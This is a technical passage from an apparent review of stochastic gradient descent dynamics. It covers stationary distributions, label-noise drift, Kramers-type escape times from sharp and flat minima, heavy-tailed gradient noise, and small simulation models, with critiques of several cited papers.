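If the noise is proportional to the curvature, G = κH, the solution is Σ = κI. With κ = 0.01, the runs have a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, whether the curvature there is 1 or 100, because the stronger noise in high-curvature directions is exactly offset by the stronger pull back towards the minimum. Near the minimum, Φ is proportional to the squared distance from it, and the entropy of the Gaussian is the same at every minimum. The volume argument for flat minima no longer applies, because it needs the runs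 to spread more widely in a flat basin.

Non-uniform noise does not always cause circulation. Near a minimum, the velocity is j = (GΣ⁻¹ − H)δ, where δ is the displacement from the minimum, and it is zero when G = κH. Circulation appears when the principal axes of the noise differ from those of the curvature.

Flat minima can still hold more mass, but now because runs leave sharp minima more easily, where the noise is stronger. For two valleys with equal loss, curvatures 1 and 2, and a ridge 0.05 above both, uniform noise gives the flatter valley about 1.4 times as much mass as the sharper one. If the noise in each valley is instead κ = 0.01 times its curvature, it is twice as strong in the sharper valley. Runs then spread equally far in both valleys, but the formula for one weight gives the flatter valley about 24 times as much mass.

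We cannot tell from the average loss which kind of noise is present. Taking the trace of the covariance equation gives an average excess loss of ½ tr(HΣ) = ½ tr G, which does not depend on the noise's directions. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a simulation with ten weights and curvatures from 1 to 100. Uniform and non-uniform noise with the same trace both gave an excess loss within 1% of the prediction.

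### Noise that vanishes at zero loss

With squared error, noise follows curvature because large gradients of the network's output raise both. The gradient of one example's loss is its residual (the output minus the label) times the output gradient, and the curvature near a good fit is the average outer product of the output gradients. For a linear regression model, *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) proves that C lies between (2E + s²)H and (4E + s²)H, where E is the excess loss and s² is the variance of random errors in the labels. The E term shrinks as the fit improves, but the s² term remains.

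If the labels contain no errors and the network fits every example, the gradient on each example is zero, and so is the noise. For one weight with U = ½hw² and G = aw², the formula gives a density proportional to |w|^(−2−h/a). The integral of this density is infinite near zero, so no stationary density exists and all the probability collapses onto the minimum.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, find the same collapse in networks whose layers only multiply matrices. These networks learn the singular values of a target matrix one after another. If the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target, each learned value follows its own one-dimensional equation. Without label errors, the stationary distribution of each value is a single point at the correct value s*. With label errors of variance s²,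 it is roughly Gaussian, and for two layers its variance is (η/B)s²s*. Trained networks behaved this way even though their layers were only approximately balanced and aligned. But Corlouer and colleagues suspect that even with label errors, the distribution shrinks to a point in the very long run.

An overparameterised network usually has a connected set of zero-loss solutions rather than a single solution. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) recounts Wojtowytsch's proof that the stationary distribution of the continuous-time model concentrates on such a set if the noise vanishes there. Wojtowytsch also described how the distribution spreads over the set. According to *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021), the distribution favours the flat parts.

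If Q is the distribution of SGD's own weights, the KL term grows without limit as Q collapses onto a point or a surface, which contradicts the claim that SGD locally minimises the training loss plus that term. If Q is instead a code for the weights of one network, as in the work of Achille and colleagues, the KL term stays finite, but nothing in the dynamics reduces it once the noise is gone.

### Label noise and drift along a valley

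Noise that persists at zero loss has a different effect. Let b(u) again be the matrix of curvatures across a valley at position u along its floor. Whatever the noise, the changing curvature pushes a run along the floor with an average force of −½ tr(b′Σ), so the complexity penalty follows from Σ:

| Noise across the valley | Covariance of the runs | Penalty added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, G = D·I | D·b⁻¹ | (D/2) log det b |
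| Proportional to curvature, G = κb | κI | (κ/2) tr b |
| None | 0 | None |

The trace and log-determinant penalties rank solutions differently. Halving a curvature of 100 lowers the trace penalty by 25κ, while halving a curvature of 1 lowers it by only 0.25κ. The log-determinant falls by the same amount in both cases. Noise that follows the curvature therefore mostly removes the sharpest directions.

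The trace penalty applies exactly under label noise, which adds a fresh random error to the label at every step. For the loss ½(output − label)² and errors of variance s², the noise covariance at a zero-loss solution is C = s²H. This gives κ = ηs²/(2B) and a penalty of ηs²/(4B) · tr H.

SGD with label noise still minimises a form of loss plus KL, in which the loss is the expected loss of weights stored at a fixed precision. Suppose that Q is a Gaussian of fixed variance κ centred on the weights. To second order, its average loss is L + (κ/2) tr H, which includes the curvature penalty. Its KL divergence from a Gaussian prior contributes the weight-decay term and a constant, but no curvature term. The preference for flatness therefore comes from the loss term, whereas under uniform noise it comes mainly from the KL term.

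*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) first showed that a zero-error solution attracts label-noise SGD only if it is a local optimum of an implicit penalty. This does not hold for SGD without label noise. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proved that label-noise SGD converges to a stationary point of the training loss plus a sharpness penalty, whose weight depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of the label noise.

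Damian and colleagues also found that large learning rates penalise large curvatures more than small ones. The reason is that discrete steps raise the stationary variance by the factor 1/(1 − ηh/2) for a weight of curvature h, as *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) proves. Putting this variance into the average force changes the penalty to

−(κ/η) log det(I − ηH/2).

For small steps, this reduces to the trace penalty. The penalty on a direction is 1.4 times its trace penalty when ηh = 1, and 3.2 times when ηh = 1.9.

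Li, Wang and Arora followed the drift for about 1/η² steps, or 10,000 at η = 0.01. The drift takes that long to become noticeable because the noise moves the weights along the valley floor by an amount of order η² per step. Their informal explanation gives twice the correct speed because it takes the variance across the valley to be η instead of η/2. Crossing into another basin would take exponentially many steps at a small learning rate, so this kind of selection happens within a single basin. Their theorem allows any noise covariance. They applied it to a model that must find k relevant inputs among d, where label-noise SGD needs a number of examples proportional to k log d, while gradient descent from a large starting point needs a number proportional to d.

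How far the drift goes depends on the network and the optimiser. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that, for the networks it covers, label-noise SGD comes close to the lowest Hessian trace of all zero-loss solutions. In the matrix-factorisation experiments of *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023), label noise lowered the Hessian trace and gave a good test loss, while ordinary mini-batch SGD ended with a much larger test loss. Under label noise, Adam minimises a different measure of sharpness from SGD, according to *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025).

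### Symmetry and exact solutions

The clearest contrast with uniform noise appears in networks that one can rescale without changing their output. Suppose that the output depends on two weights u and w only through their product, and let g be the derivative of the batch loss with respect to uw. One step of SGD changes u to u − ηwg and w to w − ηug. The cross terms cancel, and

u² − w² becomes (u² − w²)(1 − η²g²).

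Full-batch gradient descent stops changing this difference once g reaches zero. In SGD, g keeps fluctuating as long as different examples give different values of g, so the difference shrinks toward zero. It falls by a factor of e about every 10,000 steps when SGD starts from (10, 0.1) with η = 0.01 and g has a standard deviation of 1.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) derived the continuous-time version and extended it to whole layers, where SGD settles at the scale that gives the two layers equal total gradient noise. Artificial uniform noise has no such effect, and in the paper's simulations it made u² − w² move further and further from zero. Real gradient noise therefore selects one scale among all the weights that compute the same function, even without weight decay, which answers part of the rescaling objection. For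 two single weights, that scale also has the lowest Hessian trace.

The balance reduces the problem to the product v = uw, which let Ziyin and colleagues solve exactly for the stationary distribution of v. When the input x is drawn from a standard Gaussian, the label is y = x + ε with an error ε of variance 1, and the loss is (vx − y)², the average loss is lowest at v = 1. For small η/B, the most likely value of v is about 1 − 3η/B, which is below the minimiser of the training loss. The density has a heavy tail that falls as v^(−7/2) at any learning rate.

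A more drastic change comes when

η/B > E[xy] / Var[xy],

which is 1/3 in this example. All the probability then collapses onto u = w = 0 and the network learns nothing. Near zero, the gradient makes the logarithm of u grow at the rate 2E[xy], while the noise, whose strength is proportional to u, lowers that rate by 2(η/B)Var[xy]. Above the threshold the noise wins. The origin is a saddle of the loss, so SGD ends at weights that are simple in the extreme but do not fit the data.

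The stationary distribution is not unique, because weights that start at exactly zero stay there. It lies entirely on the line u = w, so its KL divergence from a Bayesian posterior over the plane is infinite in both directions. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that SGD is a poor way to sample from a posterior when the loss has symmetries.

*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the balance to a wider class of symmetries and to discrete steps. Not all of these symmetries lead to an equilibrium. If the loss depends only on the direction of a weight vector, every gradient is perpendicular to the vector, so every gradient step lengthens it, and without weight decay its length grows forever.

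### From continuous time to discrete steps

Most of these results describe the continuous-time equation. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) also justifies the equation for SGD with momentum, but still for small noise. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, object that the formal theory covers only tiny learning rates, while practical networks benefit from larger ones. Checking the equation by simulating it directly for a large network seemed to require too much computation, so they devised SVAG, an efficient algorithm that provably converges to the equation. They also derived a condition that must hold if the equation is a valid model of a given training run.

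In a small example, Corlouer and colleagues found that discrete SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the singular values, while their simulation of the equation took 30. Without label noise, the simulated values also stayed more spread out than SGD's, and their spread shrank with finer time steps.

For a single minimum, theorems from 2026 treat the discrete steps directly. *Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that a unique stationary distribution exists if runs from different starting points, given the same batches, approach each other exponentially fast. A loss with several valleys may not meet this condition. *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD* (2026) allows successive batches to depend on each other. It proves a Gaussian approximation for the distribution of Y, the displacement from the minimum divided by √η, and gives an example in which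 errors of order √η are unavoidable. In that example, the average of sin Y is about 0.2√η, or 0.02 at η = 0.01, while a centred Gaussian would give zero. The covariance equation therefore gives a good approximation near one minimum when the steps are small.

A loss with several minima is harder to analyse, because the time the equation takes to reach its stationary distribution grows exponentially as η falls. Azizian and colleagues point out that the known error bounds become useless over such long times. They instead analyse the discrete process with large-deviations theory, which estimates the probabilities of very rare events.

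Their method gives every path a cost. For Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each direction, the cost is

∫ |ẇ + ∇U|² / (2σ²) dt.

Divided by η, this is the exponent in the path weight of the transition probability. For other noise, Azizian and colleagues derive the cost from the full distribution of the gradient noise, not only its covariance. The cheapest path from one minimum to another defines a transition cost, known as the quasi-potential. Each minimum i then has an energy Eᵢ. To find it, connect all the other minima and saddles to i by a tree of transitions, add up the costs, and take the cheapest tree. In the long run,

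mass near minimum i ∝ exp(−Eᵢ/η), to leading order.

These energies replace U. For uniform Gaussian noise, Eᵢ = 2U(wᵢ)/σ² plus a constant, which agrees with the Gibbs distribution because D = ησ²/2. Azizian and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations on a two-dimensional loss with four minima, and the final positions matched the prediction.

With other noise, the minimum with the lowest loss may not have the lowest energy. Suppose that minimum A has loss 0, minimum B has loss 0.02, and the ridge between them is at 0.05. Only climbing adds to the energy, so E_A depends on the climb from B to the ridge, and E_B on the climb from A. With σ² = 1 everywhere, E_A = 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 and E_B = 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. At η = 0.01, A then holds about 55 times as much mass as B. If σ² is 4 in A's valley only, E_B falls to 0.025, and B holds about 33 times as much mass as A.

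The theorem is accurate only for the exponent in each basin's probability. Under uniform noise, a flat basin's greater width multiplies its probability by a factor that does not grow as η falls, so the energies do not include it. The theorem therefore neither confirms nor refutes the log-determinant penalty.

The energies depend on flatness through the noise. Azizian and colleagues consider a noise covariance proportional to the loss times a curvature matrix, which earlier experiments on neural networks support. For a single weight with curvature h and noise variance σ²hL, the energy needed to climb until the loss is ten times its value at the minimum is 2 ln 10/(σ²h). This is 4.6/σ² for h = 1 and 0.046/σ² for h = 100. The energy needed to leave a minimum is thus inversely proportional to its curvature but depends only logarithmically on its depth, so flatness can outweigh a large difference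 in loss. SGD then favours flat minima more strongly than it does under uniform noise, but it minimises neither the training loss nor the loss plus the KL term with a fixed β.

A follow-up, *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025), uses the same approach to bound the time SGD needs to reach the global minimum. The obstacles that are hardest to cross on the way from the starting point determine this time.

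The long-run result applies to neural networks only within limits set by the learning rate and the noise. Azizian and colleagues know of no comparable result for a learning rate that falls to zero, where the final weights depend on the starting point. They also assume that the noise acts in every direction at every point. Chaudhari and Soatto measured noise ranks of 0.3% to 2%, which conflict with this assumption, as does any network that fits all its examples exactly. As the loss at the bottom of a valley approaches zero, the logarithmic barrier to leaving it becomes infinite, so runs that reach the bottom stay there.

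## Escape times from sharp and flat minima

Most training runs are too short to visit many minima, so their outcome depends on how quickly they leave the ones they enter. If they leave sharp minima sooner than flat ones, SGD can favour flat minima long before it reaches a stationary distribution. The size of this effect depends heavily on the gradient noise.

### The Eyring–Kramers formula

Suppose that a run starts at a minimum m of the training loss and must cross a ridge to reach another minimum. The lowest pass on the ridge is a saddle s, where the loss falls in one direction, with negative curvature λ₁, and rises in all others. For uniform noise, Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, gives the mean time to reach the other minimum as

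τ ≈ (2π/|λ₁|) · √(|det H(s)| / det H(m)) · exp([L(s) − L(m)]/D).

Eyring and Kramers developed this formula for chemical reactions in 1935 and 1940. With one weight, it follows from an exact double integral,

τ = (1/D) ∫∫ exp([L(z) − L(y)]/D) dy dz,

where z runs along the route and y covers everything on the starting side of z. At low temperature, only y near the minimum and z near the saddle contribute. Laplace's approximation gives √(2πD/h) for the first region, where h is the curvature of the minimum, and √(2πD/|λ₁|) for the second. Together they give 2π/√(h|λ₁|) times the exponential of the barrier divided by D.

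The determinants can move into the exponent as logarithms. With the effective loss F = L + (D/2) log|det H|, the formula becomes

τ ≈ (2π/|λ₁|) · exp([F(s) − F(m)]/D).

For example, with one weight, a barrier of 0.1, D = 0.01 and a saddle curvature of −10, escape takes about 4,400 units of time from a minimum with curvature 100 and about 44,000 from one with curvature 1. At a learning rate of 0.001, this is 4.4 million and 44 million steps. The hundredfold difference in curvature changes the escape time by a factor of 10, while the barrier contributes a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Raising the barrier from 0.1 to 0.123 lengthens the escape as much as cutting the curvature from 100 to 1.

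The effects of curvature on escape time multiply across directions in weight space, but a direction matters only if its curvature differs between the minimum and the saddle, because equal curvatures cancel. If the minimum is 1% sharper than the saddle in each of 1,000 directions, the run escapes 145 times sooner.

The formula agrees with the stationary distribution. Two neighbouring minima share a saddle, so the ratio of their escape times equals the ratio of their basin masses. In the earlier example of a sharp minimum with loss 0 and a flat one with loss 0.02, a saddle with loss 0.1 gives escape times of about 4,400 for the sharp minimum and 5,900 for the flat one. The flat minimum's escape time is 57% of the sum of the two, which equals its share of the runs.

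Individual escape times vary widely. Berglund cites a theorem that they follow an exponential distribution when the noise is weak. With a mean of 4,400, a tenth of the runs leave within about 460 units of time, and half within about 3,000.

The Eyring-Kramers formula requires a barrier much higher than D and non-zero curvatures at the minimum and the saddle. The first full proof for many dimensions dates from 2004. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015) extends the formula to processes in which probability circulates even in the steady state.

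Raising the temperature D shortens the escape time but spreads the runs farther from the minimum. With d directions of curvature h, the mean squared distance from a minimum is dD/h, so staying within a distance ε requires D to be at most ε²h/d. In *From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons*, Shen, Herman and colleagues (2026) study losses that are sums of identical one-weight losses. At the highest fixed temperature that keeps the runs close to the best minimum, the escape time grows as exp(d·ΔL/(ε²h)), where ΔL is the barrier for one weight. With h = ε = 1 and a barrier of 0.1, the exponent is 10 for 100 weights and 100 for 1,000. Lowering the temperature during training eases this trade-off.

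In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille and colleagues use the formula with the Fisher information in place of the Hessian, though the two matrices need not agree at a saddle. They acknowledge that the formula does not apply to SGD, whose noise is far from uniform, and rely only on the tendency of higher temperatures to favour flat minima. But if two minima have equal barriers, the formula gives the flat one the same advantage at every temperature. Under uniform noise, a higher temperature favours flat minima only by making differences in loss matter less.

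### The convergence rate from 2018

In *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, Achille and colleagues go from the static part of the transition probability to a rate of convergence,

1/τ = k · exp(−ΔC/D),

where k is a constant and ΔC is the difference in complexity cost (loss plus KL) between the end and the start. They call this Kramers' rate, but Kramers' exponent contains a barrier. For a destination f, the barrier splits into two parts:

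F(s) − F(m) = [F(f) − F(m)] + [F(s) − F(f)].

The 2018 rate includes only the first part. The second part, the height of the pass above the destination, cannot appear in the static part of the transition probability, and the paper says that its rate ignores the dynamic part.

The rate would be valid if the pass were the same height above the destination in every transition compared, because k could then account for that height. At D = 0.01, an extra 0.023 of height makes the transition ten times slower. The 2018 formula gives the same rate for two routes with the same ΔC but barriers of 0.03 and 0.10, but their Kramers rates differ by a factor of about 1,100.

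Kramers' formula also applies only if the run starts at the bottom of a valley in the new task's loss. Fine-tuning starts from a minimum of the old task's loss, which may lie on a slope of the new task's loss, where the run can simply descend.

The sign of ΔC is also a problem. Training lowers the complexity cost, so ΔC is negative for a single run, and the formula gives faster convergence the more the cost falls. Achille and colleagues instead interpret ΔC as the additional complexity of the new task, so that harder tasks take longer. This is plausible, but it compares the lowest costs for two datasets, whereas an escape calculation compares points on a single loss surface.

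If the noise is uniform and the coefficient of the curvature term is corrected, exp(−ΔC/D) is the rate of crossing from one valley to its neighbour divided by the rate of crossing back, not either rate alone.

### Noise that follows the curvature

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, replace uniform noise with G = (η/2B)H, which approximates the noise of a well-trained classifier near a minimum. At a saddle, they use the absolute values of the curvatures. The temperature along the escape route is then (η/2B)h near the minimum and (η/2B)|λ₁| near the saddle, where h is the minimum's curvature in the escape direction. If the first temperature applies to a fraction q of the climb and the second to the rest, the mean escape time is

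τ ≈ (2π/|λ₁|) · exp[(2BΔL/η) · (q/h + (1 − q)/|λ₁|)].

Curvature now appears in the exponent. With a barrier of 0.1, η/2B = 0.005 and q = ½, doubling the minimum's curvature from 1 to 2 makes escape e⁵, or about 148, times faster, compared with only 1.4 times faster under uniform noise. Batch size also has an exponential effect: doubling B squares the exponential factor.

The determinants drop out of the formula because a flat valley has no volume advantage under this noise. SGD still takes longer to escape flat minima than sharp ones, but the escape time depends on curvature only along the escape route, and not on the log-determinant that links curvature to the KL penalty.

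Xie and colleagues assume that the loss is quadratic near the minimum and the saddle, that runs equilibrate inside the valley before leaving, and that the barrier is large compared with the temperature. They suggest a barrier at least 6 times the temperature, which for η = 0.01 and B = 128 means it has to exceed about 0.00023 times the curvature.

The weakest assumption is that the noise covariance at the saddle matches the size of the negative curvature there. The covariance is an average over squared gradients, which have no general reason to match it. Xie and colleagues checked their noise formula on pretrained and randomly initialised networks, but not at saddles between valleys. The factor in front of the exponential also needs correcting. Solving the one-weight case exactly, with the same two noise levels, gives 2π/h instead of 2π/|λ₁|. With this correction, escape from the sharper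 minimum in the example is 297 times faster instead of 148.

*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* also finds that, in a model with two valleys, SGD's noise gives the flat valley a larger share of runs than the valley's width alone would.

### Noise that scales with the loss

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, include another property of the noise, which is that it weakens as the loss falls. For squared error, each example adds to the noise in proportion to its squared residual, which is twice its loss. If the losses and output gradients are uncorrelated across examples, the average of their product is the product of their averages. The noise matrix is then approximately

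G = (η/B) · L(w) · H,

with H taken at the minimum. For one direction with curvature h, the exponent of the escape time is the integral of L′/G along the climb:

∫ L′ / (ηhL/B) dw = (B/ηh) · log[L(s)/L(m)].

The barrier is therefore the logarithm of a ratio of losses, as it was for Azizian and colleagues in discrete time. The exponential of this logarithm is a power, and the full formula is

τ ≈ (2π/√(h|λ₁|)) · [L(s)/L(m)]^(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2),

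where n is the number of directions with appreciable curvature. The term n/2 appears because the noise is stronger at the saddle. The stream of runs crossing the pass is therefore wider than the group around the minimum, which makes escape easier.

With η = 0.01, B = 1, h = 10 and n = 1, the power is 10.5. Climbing from a loss of 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the escape time by about 1,450. A climb of the same height from 0.01 to 0.11 multiplies it by about 86 billion. If h is 5 instead of 10, the first factor rises to about 1.5 million. The escape time from a minimum with zero loss is infinite, whereas Kramers' formula gives a finite time.

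In this result, the escape time is a power law in the ratio of losses, with the learning rate in the exponent. The escape time therefore still grows exponentially with B/η, although Huang and Deng write that the result replaces an exponential dependence on the learning rate with a power law.

Mori and colleagues conclude that a minimum is unstable if n reaches 2(B/(ηh) + 1), which is 22 in the example. They derived the escape formula for η/B approaching zero, where this threshold goes to infinity, so the threshold does not follow from the formula alone. It is independently supported by linear regression, where the stationary density is proportional to L^(−1−B/(ηh)) if all n curvatures are equal. Far from the minimum, L grows as the squared distance, so the density has a finite integral only if n is below the same threshold.

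The general derivation has a gap because it treats log L as a sum of separate functions, one for each direction. This is wrong even for a quadratic loss that is itself such a sum. The calculation is sound close to the minimum, the saddle and the assumed route between them, but it does not rule out an easier route that first climbs in a sharper direction, where the noise is stronger.

The formula also depends on the type of loss. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, Mori and colleagues found that the noise was roughly proportional to the loss in the middle of training, but to the square of the loss when the loss was very small. With the squared relation, the exponent in the one-weight calculation contains 1/L(m) − 1/L(s) instead of a logarithm, so escape from a low loss is even slower than the power law implies.

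The timing experiments for both theories agree with the predicted trends, but the neural network experiments did not identify the saddles that the runs were assumed to cross.

SGD can leave sharp minima more readily than flat ones and still not end at a flat one. In the exactly solvable model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), SGD reaches the flattest global minimum only if the label noise is equally strong in every direction. If the noise is unequal, SGD moves towards sharper solutions, while full-batch gradient descent has no such tendency once it is at a minimum.

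### Heavy-tailed noise

All these formulas assume Gaussian noise, in which very large kicks are extremely rare. In 2019 Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban argued that gradient noise is closer to a Lévy stable distribution. Under such a distribution, the probability of a kick larger than x falls only as x^(−α), with α below 2, and the variance is infinite.

Under heavy-tailed noise, a run can leave a valley in a single jump. Jumps longer than the distance a to the edge occur at a rate proportional to a^(−α), so the mean escape time is proportional to a^α. It depends mainly on the valley's width and hardly at all on the barrier's height. With α = 1.5, doubling the width multiplies the mean escape time by about 2.8. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) develops this theory further.

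Xie and colleagues objected that the 2019 study had treated the gradient's values for different weights as samples from one distribution. If each weight has Gaussian noise of a different strength, the pooled values look heavy-tailed. When Xie and colleagues compared different batches instead, the noise looked Gaussian for batches of more than 16 examples, in a small network on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10. They also argued that the variance is finite in practice, so averages over large batches should approach a Gaussian, but accepted that this argument fails for batches of about one example.

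Language models give stronger evidence of heavy tails. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimated α separately for different weight matrices in a model with 287 million weights. In the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, α was close to 2, the Gaussian value. It was between 1.18 and 1.27 in one group of matrices in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. These estimates still pool the weights within a matrix, so the objection of Xie and colleagues applies to them too. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) avoided much of this problem by examining randomly chosen weights of a small language model, and it also found tails heavier than a Gaussian's.

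A likely cause is the text itself. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) notes that a few words are very common and most are rare. Suppose a weight receives a gradient only when a certain rare word appears, which happens in one batch in 1,000. When the word appears, the gradient is about 32 standard deviations in size. The variance is finite, but a Gaussian would describe this noise very poorly. The Lévy formula would not follow either, because it requires a tail that extends well beyond the size of the valley.

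The weights can also have a heavy-tailed distribution even when every kick is Gaussian. For example, Mori and colleagues found a power-law density for linear regression, which arises because the noise grows with the loss. Heavy tails in the weights are therefore not evidence of Lévy noise. Huang and Deng list this mechanism and the uneven frequency of words as alternatives to the Lévy account, and say the question is still actively debated.

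Work from late 2026 suggests that the answer depends on the noise level. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) predicts the mean and covariance of the weights during training. Its predictions were accurate at intermediate noise levels, but their errors grew at higher levels as the distribution of losses across runs became heavy-tailed. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) proposes an intermediate class of tails for gradient noise.

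Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient, makes single-jump escapes less likely. If the longest possible step is shorter than the distance to the edge of the valley, escape requires several large steps in the same direction, which is much rarer than a single large step.

Kramers' formula is therefore right for artificial uniform noise, but Huang and Deng reject it for SGD. For squared error with moderate batches, they favour the logarithmic barrier of Mori and colleagues, which has the best theoretical support despite a gap in its proof. For image classifiers trained with cross-entropy, Gaussian noise that depends on both curvature and loss is a reasonable model, but the exact escape law is uncertain at low loss. For language models, there is good evidence of heavy tails, but it does not establish that runs leave valleys by Lévy jumps.

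## Simulations and small models

Predicted escape times and basin masses are hard to check in a large network because nobody can list all its minima or find every saddle between them. Several groups have therefore studied systems with one weight, two weights or a few linear layers, where they can compare SGD runs with a calculation.

### A regression with one weight

In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille and colleagues trained a model with a single weight θ. For each dataset they drew a mean uniformly between −1 and 1, and then 100 numbers from a Gaussian with that mean and variance 1. The model had to learn the average of the 100 numbers by minimising

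L(θ) = (1/100) Σ (xᵢ − φ(θ))²,

where φ is a fixed function that takes the same value at several points. The loss therefore has several equally deep minima. They differ in sharpness because φ is steeper near θ = 0. This imitates a large network, in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

Achille and colleagues repeated the training over many datasets and batch sizes. With smaller batches, the final weights lay further from the steep region, where the Fisher information is high. Smaller batches also reduced the Shannon information, which measures how much the final weight reveals about the dataset. Both kinds of information were highest with full-batch gradient descent.

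So noise can steer SGD towards flat minima when all the minima fit equally well. But the result doesn't confirm the Eyring–Kramers formula, which Achille and colleagues cite to explain this preference. Under uniform noise, the share of runs in each of several equally deep minima would be roughly proportional to its width at any temperature, so in the long run the batch size would make little difference. The noise in this model also isn't uniform. The gradient for example i is −2(xᵢ − φ)φ′, where φ′ is the slope of φ. Its variance is about 4φ′², and the curvature at a minimum is 2φ′², so the noise variance is roughly proportional to the curvature.

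If φ is smooth, the continuous-time equation cannot describe moves between the minima. A smooth function that takes the same value at two points must have a turning point between them, where φ′ = 0. The gradient of every example is zero there, and so is the noise, so a continuous path cannot get across. SGD can move between the minima only by taking a step long enough to jump over the turning point. Small batches and steep slopes both make long steps more common. This fits the observed trend, but the escape formulas do not describe this mechanism.

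In this experiment, Achille and colleagues obtained the Shannon information of about 4 nats by placing a Gaussian with variance 1/F around each final weight, where F is the Fisher information. They did not use the actual spread of the SGD runs. Their value for the Gaussian code, 4,000 to 5,000 nats, cannot be right for a single weight. With the best Gaussian prior, the average KL divergence is the average of log(λ/σ), where λ is the standard deviation of the prior and σ that of the code. A value of 4,000 nats would require λ to be e⁴⁰⁰⁰ times σ. Either the calculation contains an error or the number refers to something else.

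### Two valleys that separate during training

A model by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Transient Learning Dynamics Drive Escape from Sharp Valleys in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also considers when SGD moves between valleys during training. Their study starts with an experiment on a small network and 1,000 MNIST images, in which they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent at various points in a run. Full-batch gradient descent has no noise, so it descends into the valley the run occupies at that point. Branches from step 20 ended at sharp solutions with a high test loss, and later branches ended at flatter ones with a lower test loss. After the training loss had fallen below about 0.1, all branches reached nearly the same solution. The run had stopped changing valleys, which Yang and colleagues call freezing.

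The model has two weights: y measures progress down a long slope, and x is the position across it. At y = 0 there is a single valley, which forks as y grows into a flat branch and a sharp one, separated by a ridge that gets higher. The two valley floors have the same loss at every y, and the sharp valley's curvature is always ρ times the flat one's. The noise is proportional to the curvature, G = κH, where κ is proportional to the learning rate and falls with batch size.

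Under such noise the runs have the same standard deviation, √κ, in both valleys. The flat valley holds more runs because its floor is further from the ridge. Write d for this distance. To leave, a run needs a fluctuation of d/√κ standard deviations, so the escape time grows as exp(d²/2κ). At a fixed y, the formula for one weight gives the stationary odds

flat : sharp = ρ · exp[(d_flat² − d_sharp²)/(2κ)].

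Yang and colleagues have √ρ in place of ρ because they calculate how long a run takes to reach the ridge but leave out that a run on the ridge is √ρ times as likely to settle on the flat side as on the sharp side. For uniform noise, they give the flat valley a share of ρ/(1 + ρ), but integrating exp(−L/D) gives √ρ/(1 + √ρ), which is 59% instead of 67% for ρ = 2. Both corrections strengthen their conclusion that SGD's noise favours the flat valley more than uniform noise does.

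Yang and colleagues also express the result as an effective potential. The noise makes the flat valley √ρ times deeper, measured from the ridge, and the sharp one √ρ times shallower. With ρ = 4 and a ridge 0.05 above both floors, the runs behave as if the flat valley were 0.10 deep and the sharp one 0.025. This correction is not a KL penalty, because it depends on the height of the ridge and stays the same size however weak the noise is. The log-determinant penalty depends only on the minimum, and its contribution to the effective loss shrinks in proportion to the temperature.

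Yang and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations for each combination of learning rate and noise strength, starting half of the runs on each side of the ridge. The share that ended in the flat valley rose steeply with both settings, and runs kept crossing the ridge for longer. The stationary odds imply the opposite effect of noise at a fixed y, where stronger noise weakens the preference for the flat valley because κ is in the denominator of the exponent.

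Freezing explains the difference. As y grows, the valleys move apart and crossings become rarer. They effectively stop when d_sharp²/(2κ) reaches some value E, because leaving the sharp valley then takes too long compared with the progress along y. Since d_flat² = ρ · d_sharp², the odds at that moment are

ρ · exp[(ρ − 1)E].

Stronger noise delays freezing until the valleys are further apart. In Yang and colleagues' approximation, doubling the noise κ raises the E at which runs freeze by ½ log 2. For example, if ρ = 2 and the runs freeze at E = 2, the flat valley holds 94% of them. Doubling κ would reduce this share to 84% if the valleys stayed where they were, but the share rises to 95% because crossings continue for longer.

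The predicted gain is much smaller than the steep rise in the simulations might suggest. Part of that rise probably comes from the starting positions. Half of the runs start in the flat valley, so the final share is 50% when the noise is too weak for any crossing. The approximation also stops applying when the noise is so strong that the ridge never becomes high enough to stop the crossings. Freezing then never occurs, and more noise should weaken the preference for the flat valley.

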